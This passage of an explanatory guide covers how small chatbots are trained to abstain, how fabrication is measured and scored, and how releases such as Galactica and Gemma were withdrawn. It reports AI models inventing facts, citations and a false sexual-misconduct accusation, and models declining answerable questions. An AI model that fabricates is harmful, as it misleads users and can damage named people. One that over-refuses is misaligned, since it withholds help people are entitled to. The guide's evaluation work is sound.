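A model can also abstain too little when the form of a question changes. Some questions name the possible answers, as in "Which lighthouse is older, the north one or the south one?" The R-Tuning model abstained on 6% of these questions and got 44% wrong, while the model trained with the reward abstained on 15% and got 17% wrong.

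### Choosing a method for a small chatbot

Relabelling is the easiest method to add to an Alpaca-style recipe, because it changes only the training data. The developer should question the base model repeatedly, relabel only the questions it always gets wrong, and include questions of each type that the model can answer and some that it can't. Maths problems and creative requests should keep their full answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse them. If there are no correct answers to check against, the model's own probabilities are a reasonable substitute for short factual questions.

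Training with rewards is worth trying if relabelling makes the chatbot refuse too much, but it takes more computing time. Pan and colleagues' run on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 107 hours of graphics-processor time for 20 training steps on 656 questions, more than four times what Stanford used to fine-tune Alpaca. The developer should track the share of answerable questions that the model still answers during training, because the average reward can rise while that share falls to zero.

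The threshold should reflect the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong opening date does three times as much harm as a right one does good, a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer matches the developer's aim. The chatbot should then answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. A small model rarely has that good a chance on obscure harbours, so the traveller will often get "I don't know".

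## Measuring how often the model fabricates

Developers can train a chatbot on when to abstain, but they have to test it to learn how often it still makes things up. They should test the version that users will get, with the same compression, sampling settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question).

### Five tests in order

The first test helps to find the cause of the errors, and the last best predicts what users will see.

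1. Compare the chatbot with its base model on facts sorted in advance into known and unknown.
2. Ask short factual questions with one right answer, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.
3. Mix in questions that have no answer.
4. Have the chatbot write long answers, and check them claim by claim.
5. Try a sample of the questions that its users are likely to ask.

For the first test, suppose the base model knows 80 of 200 opening dates. After fine-tuning, the chatbot gets 68 of those 80 right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 4. Of the 120 unknown dates, it gets 2 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 68. The 8 errors are facts that the model lost or can no longer recall, so the developer should look at early stopping or self-distillation. The 50 errors are guesses, so the developer should also work on abstention. From the total of 58 errors alone, the developer could not tell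 which problem is bigger.

The third test needs both the share of unanswerable questions that the chatbot declines and the share of answerable ones that it declines. Becker and colleagues used the UnknownBench benchmark, part of which replaces nouns in real questions with invented concepts. On that part, their Recall Rewrite model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. Their other figures imply that it also declined about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. The F1 score, a common way to combine such results, rose from 58.0 to 69.9, but the share of all questions that the model handled correctly rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%. Some of the refusals of answerable questions may have been sensible, because a small model doesn't know the answer to all of them.

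The fifth test matters because general scores can mislead about a particular subject. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models in six subject areas, and none led in all six. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. The developer of a travel chatbot could collect 300 questions from trial users, keep the users' mix of easy and obscure questions, and look up the answers in harbour authorities' records. This sample should include requests to compare two harbours or plan a day's route, because the usual tests of long answers, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, only ask for descriptions of one person or thing at a time.

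### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of guessing a lighthouse's opening year correctly, guessing scores 0.01 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

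Kalai and colleagues then argue that this way of scoring causes hallucination to persist after pre-training. Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and models, so a change that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions can make a model look worse. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench rates answers out of 10, and a grader following its instructions might give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 for not helping the user, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

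The proof covers only the incentive. It is harder to establish how strongly that incentive affects real development, since companies rarely publish the changes they rejected. But a developer who picks the best of several saved versions of a model by accuracy alone faces the same incentive.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. By the same sum as for training rewards, answering then pays when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the developer sets t = L/(1 + L). Multiplying out gives t + tL = L, so t = L(1 − t), and

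L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. At a threshold of 0%, the penalty is zero, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

Now suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions. Chatbot A always answers, while Chatbot B abstains on 60.

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 30 / 70 / 0 | 28 / 12 / 60 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 28% |
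| Errors as a share of all questions | 70% | 12% |
| Errors as a share of answers given | 70% | 30% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 17% |
| Total score at penalty 1 | −40 | +16 |
| Total score at penalty 3 | −180 | −8 |

Chatbot A is more accurate than Chatbot B but does worse on every other measure. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, both score below a chatbot that says "I don't know" to all 100 questions, which scores zero. Chatbot B is right in 70% of the answers it gives, but it would need to be right in more than 75% to score above zero. It could do this by abstaining a little more. If its ten least certain answers included four right ones and six wrong ones, dropping them would leave 24 right and 6 wrong, for a score of +6.

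As a second step, Kalai and colleagues state the scoring rule in the question itself. They call this an open rubric. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing between guessing, as in an exam, and abstaining, as when someone asks about the load limit of a lift. In their version, the question includes the credit for abstaining. Giving abstentions a credit of t and wrong answers zero produces the same incentives as a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers.

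One test of a consistency check used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Four frontier models answered each question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the average score per question with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty 0 stated | Penalty 1 stated |
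|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no rule was stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, it removed about 7 right answers per 100 questions, but also about 30 wrong ones. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score. At penalty 0, Kalai and colleagues changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that column shows only that the method need not lower accuracy when the stated rule favors guessing.

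At penalties 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At penalty 3, the models were told to answer only when they were more than 75% sure, but stating this rule did not make their confidence accurate. Their negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

The instruction alone can also change the results considerably. When the question stated no rule, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the question told them to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier score was lower because it abstained rather than because it knew less.

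Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of open rubrics, which is that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. The developer of a small chatbot should therefore choose a penalty that reflects the harm of a wrong answer, and use it to score answers given under the normal system prompt. A second run with the penalty stated in the prompt shows whether the model can adjust. If it can, adding the penalty to the system prompt may be an easy improvement.

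### Rival meanings of "hallucination rate"

Researchers have used more than one of the three error rates in the table for Chatbots A and B as a hallucination rate. OpenAI uses errors as a share of all questions, which gives Chatbot B 12%. Jackson and colleagues point out that SimpleQA and another benchmark, HalluLens, use the share of attempted answers that are correct. That share is 70% for Chatbot B, so 30% of its attempted answers are wrong.

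Jackson and colleagues themselves use the third rate:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

- i is the number of incorrect answers.
- p is the number of partly correct answers, such as "25" when the exact figure is 24.8.
- a is the number of abstentions.

This formula excludes right answers and measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Chatbot B's rate is 17%. The rate is useful for judging whether a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong, but it does not measure the share of the model's answers that are false.

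Mixing up these rates leads to false comparisons. The summary of arrowtsx.dev's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as the open-weight model GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. Those rates are the share of wrong answers among only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, including those it didn't answer. If GPT-5.5 got 55% of all questions right and GLM-5.2 got 25%, they would give about 39 and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, a ratio of less than two.

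Calibration error cannot replace a hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have perfect calibration. Calibration error is still worth reporting alongside the error rates, since a released chatbot may use confidence to decide when to abstain. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration scores in any of the reports they examined for recent models from nine major families. They also warn that a model can push its expected calibration error towards zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. Chatbot A could do this by stating 30% confidence in each of its 100 answers, which would not help anyone identify the 70 wrong ones.

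The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, which Che and colleagues' reward also penalises. Lower scores are better. Chatbot A, which is right 30% of the time, would score 0.21 by reporting 30% confidence in every answer, but 0.01 by reporting 90% for each right answer and 10% for each wrong one.

### Small models on current tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without documents or search, and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score counts 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and is scaled to run from −100 to 100. At release, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth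 of 36.

The current version of AA-Omniscience, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the best model in December 2026, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It lists the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, for a very small model, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* places the same model among the strongest with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

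LFM3-1.7B's lower hallucination rate doesn't show that it is more reliable than Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's two scores imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. The formula divides that 12% by the 21% of questions Fable doesn't answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Yet only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. LFM3-1.7B gets at most 8% of all questions wrong, but if it answers fewer than about 7% correctly, more than half of its answers are false. Its low rate does show that a model with under 2 billion parameters can learn to decline most questions it can't answer.

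Results for an earlier pair of Liquid AI models allow a fuller comparison. Each model has 8 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. According to the model card reproduced in Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, the newer model's gains came from reasoning, more pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong share of answers given |
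|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 7.3% | 92.5% | −78 | 86 | 92% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8.7% | 36.5% | −25 | 33 | 79% |

The last column leaves out partly correct answers. The newer model gives 53 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, although its factual knowledge is hardly greater. About four in five of the answers it does give are still wrong, so the lower hallucination rate would not reassure a user who has just received one.

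Not all small models abstain this well. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* notes that small models generally struggle with hallucination and reports an index of −83 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. A model can score that low only if at least 83% of its answers are wrong.

These questions are very hard for small models. Jackson and colleagues had an automated system write them so that only an expert would know the answers, and used frontier models to check that the questions were difficult enough. A developer who tests a small chatbot on them mostly learns whether the chatbot abstains. To test whether it has also become too cautious, the developer needs easier questions, including ones that the base model answers reliably.

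At least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Out of those 15 points, Chatbot A would earn 3, a chatbot that never answers 5 and Chatbot B about 7. Chatbot B would still gain from one more guess if that guess had more than about a 44% chance of being right, which is far too low a threshold for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

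### Checking long answers claim by claim

Tests that use short questions don't show how often a chatbot fabricates in a longer answer, such as three paragraphs about a harbour. FActScore, a method for scoring long answers, breaks them into claims. Becker and colleagues ran it as follows.

1. The chatbot writes a biography of each of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages.
2. A program splits each biography into sentences, and GPT-4 breaks the sentences into claims that make sense on their own.
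3. A search finds the five Wikipedia passages most relevant to each claim.
4. GPT-4o mini compares the claim with the passages and labels it true, false or not known.
5. The score for a biography is the share of its claims labelled true, leaving out those labelled not known. FActScore is the average over all 500 biographies.

WildHalu uses the same steps, but the chatbot writes a paragraph on what it knows about each subject, and the evidence comes from Google Search because many of the subjects are not on Wikipedia.

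Leaving out claims labelled "not known" can overstate the accuracy of a chatbot that invents obscure details. Suppose it writes that the lighthouse stands on the harbour wall, that it was first lit in 1871 and that Thomas Hargreave designed it. If the evidence confirms the location, gives the year as 1858 and doesn't mention a designer, the score is one true claim out of two, or 50%, because it leaves out the invented designer. For a chatbot that covers obscure subjects, the developer should report how many claims the judge could not settle and look up a sample of them by hand.

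The treatment of refusals has an even larger effect. FActScore, as Becker and colleagues calculate it, gives a refusal 100%. Their Recall Rewrite model, trained on answers cut down to what the base model could recall, declined 252 of the 500 biographies and scored 76.4. If m is the average score of the 248 biographies it did write, then

(252 × 100 + 248 × m) / 500 = 76.4

so m is about 52. The model trained with ordinary SFT declined only 4 people and scored 34.1, which gives an average of about 34 for the biographies it wrote. The published score therefore rose by 42 points, but the average for written biographies rose by only 19. Counting refusals as fully correct produced the other 23. A chatbot that refused all 500 requests would score 100.

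Counting refusals as zero reverses the ranking, with scores of about 26 for Recall Rewrite and 33 for ordinary SFT. That is unfair too, because Recall Rewrite mostly declined to write about people the ordinary model wrote falsehoods about. The clearest solution is to report the number of refusals separately from the accuracy of the written answers. The developer should also compare the two models on the subjects both answered, so that neither gains by skipping hard ones.

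### When the judge is wrong

Thousands of answers are too many to check by hand, so researchers usually have another language model grade them, but these judges make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Becker and colleagues found that their judge marked generic claims as true even when the biography described someone who doesn't exist. For example, a judge could easily accept "She has released several albums" when the real person is an archer.

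Splitting answers into claims can also go wrong. Becker and colleagues found that FActScore's original instructions for this step worked poorly on general chatbot answers. The instructions produced claims such as "He has appeared in numerous films", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. The team switched to instructions from another method, VeriScore, that ask for self-contained claims.

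Unclear grading rules also cause errors. Jackson and colleagues told their judge to count "100.2 million" as correct when the expected answer is 100 million, but a later example in the same instructions marks "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the expected answer is 28 million. In another example, a height of 1.75 metres is accepted as correct for someone who is 1.73 metres tall. A developer should decide how to grade such cases before testing, particularly for dates and doses, where a small difference may matter.

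Jackson and colleagues chose their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. A developer can do the same by grading 200 answers by hand and comparing the results with the judge's. Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong answers but also marks 5% of right answers as wrong. If w is the true share of wrong answers, the judge will report

0.90·w + 0.05·(1 − w)

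Suppose an automated judge flags 90% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. It will flag 30.5% of all answers when 30% are wrong, but 9.3% when only 5% are wrong, nearly double the true figure. The judge's mistakes therefore distort the result more as the chatbot improves. The developer can correct the flagged share by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.85, provided that the hand-graded sample used to estimate the judge's error rates resembles the rest of the answers.

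The choice of judge can also favour one model over another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a judge with unreliable confidence biases rankings. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about their questions, because GPT-5 wrote them and the wording may suit OpenAI's models. If a stronger model supplied a chatbot's training answers, a judge from a different developer is the safer choice.

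Results can differ even on tests with the same name. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while Kalai and colleagues reported 16.0% and 20.8% for what appears to be the same model. The grader, settings or model version may have differed. A developer comparing a new chatbot with an older one should therefore run both again with the same prompt and grader.

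### Leaked questions

A chatbot may do well on a public test because its training data contained the questions. SimpleQA's questions and answers are online, so they can end up in pre-training text or fine-tuning chats. The chatbot then gets these facts right without being more reliable on other facts.

Keeping most of the questions private reduces the risk that models memorise them. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of theirs, chosen to give similar results to the full set. A model that had memorised the public questions should do better on those, so a gap between the two sets would suggest a leak. When v1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared the two sets for 86 models. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991). This suggests there was no widespread leak, though one that affected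 a single model might not show up in the average.

The developer of a small chatbot can search the fine-tuning data for the test questions and remove any matches. This won't find reworded copies, and the pre-training text is often unavailable to search. The developer can better avoid testing on questions the model has already seen by writing new ones from sources that few websites quote, such as a harbour authority's paper records. Those questions should also be kept out of later training runs. If each round of fine-tuning aims to fix the errors from the last test, the test gradually becomes part of the training.

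### How many questions are enough

Chatbot B got 12 of its 40 answers wrong, or 30%. If the questions are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval shows which true error rates are reasonably compatible with that result. The Wilson interval works better for small samples than the simpler method of adding and subtracting about two standard errors:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

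Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.30 and n = 40, the interval is (0.348 ± 0.150)/1.096, or 18% to 45%. A chatbot that answers only when it is at least 75% likely to be right should get no more than 25% of its answers wrong. Because the interval extends both below and above 25%, the developer can't tell from this test whether Chatbot B meets that standard.

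To estimate an error rate of 30% to within 3 percentage points, the developer needs about 900 answers. If the chatbot abstains on 60% of questions, getting 900 answers takes about 2,250 questions. Most small projects can't write that many questions, but they can still detect large differences between two versions by testing both on the same ones. Kalai and colleagues did this with a permutation test. They took the difference between the two scores on each question and calculated how often randomly swapping the scores would produce an average difference as large as the real one. Questions on which both versions score the same add no noise to the comparison.

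For long answers, the effective sample size is closer to the number of subjects than the number of claims. The ordinary SFT model described the archer Maja Jager as a singer, and that one mistake led to 21 false claims. Treating them as 21 independent errors would make the confidence interval far too narrow. The developer can instead draw whole biographies at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score, and do this a thousand times to see how much the score varies.

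If a chatbot correctly answers all 50 questions in a test about medicine doses, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers with no mistakes.

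## Choosing what to release and when to withdraw it

Suppose testing shows that a chatbot gives 12 false answers per 100 questions. Those errors do no harm while the chatbot stays on the developer's laptop, but a public demo that receives 10,000 questions a day would give about 1,200 false answers a day. Before launch, the developer has to decide which parts of the project to release, who may use them and how to withdraw them.

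### The forms a release can take

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged AI releases on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. An API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's program send questions to a model that runs on the maker's servers. The maker of a small chatbot rarely picks just one level, because they can release each part of the project separately.

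| Release | Who meets the false answers | What the maker can still correct | What the maker cannot recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Readers, in a few chosen examples | The text | The published method |
| Training data | Developers, then users of any model trained on it | The hosted file | Copies, and models that learned from them |
| Code | Nobody, until someone trains a model with it | Later versions | Copies |
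| Weights | Anyone who runs the model or a product built on it | Later versions | Every downloaded copy |
| Developer access (API) | Developers and their products' users | The model, filters and system prompt, for everyone at once | Past answers |
| Public demo | Anyone with the link | The same, plus the page itself | Past answers and screenshots |

An error in training data reaches users least directly, through the models trained on it. Alpaca's invented summary of a BBC page was harmless in the data file, but anyone who trained a model on that file also trained it to make up summaries. Correcting the file later doesn't fix models already trained on it.

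Weights are the hardest part of a release to withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a hosting site can delete a model, which deters casual users, but people who saved a copy can keep using and sharing it. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for all users at once, whereas the maker of an open-weight model can't make anyone install an update.

How easy a model is to use also affects who sees its errors. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a chat page opens a model to people with no technical background, while models that people run on their own machines are hard to monitor. The maker of a downloadable model will therefore hear about a false answer only if somebody reports it.

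Keeping the weights private doesn't make a model more truthful. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that five open-weight models hallucinated 41.3% of their academic references on average, and five closed models 42.3%. Releasing the weights does change what the maker can do about an error after launch.

It therefore makes sense to release the weights last. A developer could first give 50 harbour staff access to a hosted chatbot, then open a public demo, and publish the weights only after fixing the problems those users found.

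### Narrowing the task

The developer of a chatbot that covers 40 harbours, with ten facts about each, can check all 400 facts. This is impossible for a chatbot that answers questions about anything. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) describes a research assistant that sorts requests by task and uses a different search method for each. With suitable retrieval, small models performed almost as well as larger systems, particularly on tasks that needed answers with citations.

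The interface has to enforce the limit on what users can ask. If they choose a harbour and a topic from menus, they can't ask about a senator. An instruction above an open text box to ask only about harbours is much weaker, because people will type whatever they like.

### Answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents, pastes the most relevant passages into the prompt and has the model answer from them. This can work offline, since a phone can store leaflets on 40 harbours.

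Chatbots can be much more accurate when given passages that contain the answer. In *NanoKnow*, a chatbot with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 22% of one set of factual questions from memory, and 48% when given a passage from its training text that contained the answer. On another set, whose questions people had written from particular passages, supplying those passages raised its accuracy from 17% to 74%.

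A real search also returns irrelevant passages. Another version of the same model got 49% of questions right when given only the passage containing the answer, 45% when one irrelevant passage followed it, and 38% when four did. It got 19% right with only an irrelevant passage, compared with 23% from memory. A small chatbot should therefore get a few good passages instead of a long list.

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the knowledge. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that two retrieval systems raised the average score of Google's Gemma 4 on 250 fusion science questions from 34.7 to 48.5 and 49.4. The much stronger GPT-5.4 improved from 63.2 to 64.5 at most, and it scored higher without documents than Gemma 4 with them.

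Results on medical questions were less encouraging. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) gave five models the top five documents from each of four collections. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% without documents, 80.9% with abstracts of medical papers and 77.3% with doctors' replies to patients. Exam questions often test reasoning about a case, and a loosely related document may only distract the model. Gains on open questions were mostly small, but the scores mainly measured how much wording an answer shared with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether it was true.

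Pandey (2026) reached the most pessimistic conclusion in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* When Qwen2.5 7B, compressed to 4 bits, was given passages containing the correct answer, it correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed from memory. It also got wrong 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Those figures probably overstate the problem. Pandey chose passages by searching for the answer's wording in about 2% of English Wikipedia, and a passage can mention "1858" without giving the year the lighthouse opened. *NanoKnow* used a language model to check such matches in a far larger collection, and about one in ten questions that had a match had only coincidental ones. Pandey counted refusals as failures, and they made up 24% of the 7B model's errors, but some of them may therefore have been the right response. The scoring also required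 an exact match, and a looser rule raised the 14.6% to about 21%.

Another difficulty with web search is that the model may answer from its outdated memory instead of the search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 223 facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Every model got the same ten search results for each fact and could open the pages. Of the three models below, only Qwen3 8B is small enough for most phones and laptops.

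| Model | Correct, when it answered open questions | Searches in which it opened no page | Answers with a citation that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Across all the models, answers based only on the short extracts in the search results were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Qwen3 8B accepted an outdated claim about a player's club in 16 of 49 cases, and in 8 of 49 when the prompt included the player's current Wikipedia page. In these 8 failures, the new club ranked above the old one in the model's earlier layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last layers.

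A citation can make a false answer more convincing. When the models gave an outdated answer to an open question that asked for a source, 27 of their 33 citations contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 when the answer was current. A program that checks each answer against its cited page before showing the answer would catch many outdated answers, but it would miss those where the page is also old. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna named a former chief executive of PayPal as the current one and cited an old article on PayPal's site.

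The developer also has to decide what the chatbot does when its search finds nothing useful. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that 98% of the wrong answers from a commercial product, CustomGPT.ai, came with sources attached. The product usually declined to answer when its search returned nothing, so most of its errors came from passages that didn't contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested declining some questions based partly on whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them. This reduced hallucinations by 2–10% among the questions the models answered.

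A sensible rule for the harbour chatbot is to answer only when a passage names the right harbour and states the fact, and otherwise to show the closest leaflet. For example, if no leaflet gives the lighthouse's opening date, the chatbot shows the traveller the closest leaflet and doesn't give a date.

### Blocking questions about people and restricting access

A false accusation can damage someone's life, which is more serious than wasting a visitor's time with a false date. A chatbot for harbours doesn't need to answer questions about anyone's crimes, health or sex life, so the developer can block such questions. The block should cover public figures as well as private persons, because a rule that protected only private persons would have let through a question about a senator. A list of protected names would miss most people.

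Any such filter also blocks harmless questions. Suppose users ask for this kind of information in 50 of 10,000 questions, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks about 48 questions correctly and about 100 by mistake. Vice reported that the demo of Meta's Galactica returned nothing for "racism", "AIDS" or "queer theory", probably because of crude automated filters.

Filters work only where the developer controls the system, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. The developer can also train the model to decline these questions, so that downloaded copies also decline them by default.

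Restricting access reduces the number of people who see a chatbot's errors if someone checks who the users are, as with invitation-only accounts. Google found with Gemma that asking users to tick a box confirming they are developers is not enough.

### Galactica, November 2022

Meta launched Galactica, a language model trained on scientific literature to assist scientists, on 15 November 2022. According to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, Meta encouraged everyone to try the public demo. Vice reported that Galactica wrote authoritative-sounding articles with no research behind them and cited nonexistent papers under real scientists' names. Critics included Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who called the model dangerous.

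Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, about two days after the launch. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) prints the full statement, which thanked people for their feedback and said the team had "paused the demo for now". The statement gave no reason and did not mention false answers.

The models stayed available to researchers. The same article described this as access on request, but the statement set no such condition. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* on 29 November that anyone could still use the model's code.

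Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the release of Galactica, describing it as a demo rather than a finished product and comparing it to a driving assistant (The Decoder, *Danger to science*, 2022). The comparison is only partly fair, because a driver can see the car drift out of its lane, while a reader has to look up an invented reference to discover that it is false.

A member of the Galactica team gave a more candid account a year later, which Willison (2023) quoted. The overstretched team of eight released "a base model without checks", though with four disclaimers. It wanted to learn what scientists would ask and use their questions in later training. It had foreseen the likely criticisms and felt that journalists had tested the model outside its field, but accepted that "we should have known better". Learning what users ask is a good reason for a trial, but a few hundred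 invited scientists could have supplied the questions.

### Gemma in AI Studio, October 2025

Gemma is Google's family of small open-weight models. In a letter dated 30 October 2025, Senator Blackburn (2025) told Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. When someone asked whether anyone had ever accused her of rape, Gemma described an incident in a 1987 election campaign and added links to news articles. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation existed, that the campaign took place in 1998, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

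Google announced on the evening of Friday 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*, noted that Blackburn had published her letter only hours earlier. The timing suggests that it prompted the removal, but Google did not mention the letter. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Google cited reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio. It said it had never intended Gemma for consumers and was removing it to prevent confusion. Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

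Google had a reasonable case, because AI Studio required users to confirm that they were developers, and developers choosing a model need to see its faults. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, a Google vice-president had called hallucination a known issue that the company was working hard to reduce. But VentureBeat pointed out that AI Studio is friendlier to beginners than Google's other developer platform, so it was predictable that non-developers would use it.

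Blackburn sent a second letter on 21 November, quoted in her office's press release *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She argued that the removal had not contained the model, because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right, but this also means that Google could not have met her demand to shut its models down completely, at least for the copies that other people held.

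She also observed that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent accusations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented the harm. The comparison shows that Google had a safer system to offer the public, but not that it could have made a much smaller model, working from memory, equally reliable. She also accuses Google of bias against conservatives in her letters, but her examples can't establish that without answers to the same questions about other politicians.

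### How the three withdrawals compare

| | Alpaca | Galactica | Gemma in AI Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Academic researchers | Scientists | Developers |
| Warning or check | The announcement called hallucination common | Four disclaimers | Users had to confirm that they were developers |
| Stated reason for withdrawal | Hosting costs and inadequate content filters | None | Non-developers asking factual questions |
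| What remained public | Data and code, with weights added later | Models and code | API access and downloadable weights |

Google came closest to admitting that false answers were the problem, although it blamed the people asking the questions. Stanford had given the clearest warning about hallucination, but it was in the announcement, which visitors who went straight to the demo might never have read.

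All three makers had specialists in mind but let the public ask anything. This mattered more than the wording of the warnings. A scientist using Galactica to draft a summary of a field they know well might notice a false reference, but a student asking for the same summary probably wouldn't. The makers could have tested each model on questions from likely users as well as from specialists.

Withdrawing only the chat page was still worthwhile, because the page was the easiest way to reach the model for people who could not judge its answers. The remaining users had to write code or install software. However, the withdrawal did not protect people using other companies' products built on the same weights.

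### Small open-weight releases in 2026

A developer who builds on a small model from 2026 needs to know what its maker tested. Liquid AI's results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B are the most useful of three recent examples because they include both accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. About four in five of the model's answers on that test were wrong, which is a strong argument against using the model as a reference work, even if its licence permits it.

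Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. The scores The Decoder reported at the launch came from GPQA Diamond, a science test. The 26-billion-parameter version got 79.2%, and a rival, Qwen3.5 9B, got 80.6%. A model can do well on that test and still make up facts, such as the date a lighthouse opened.

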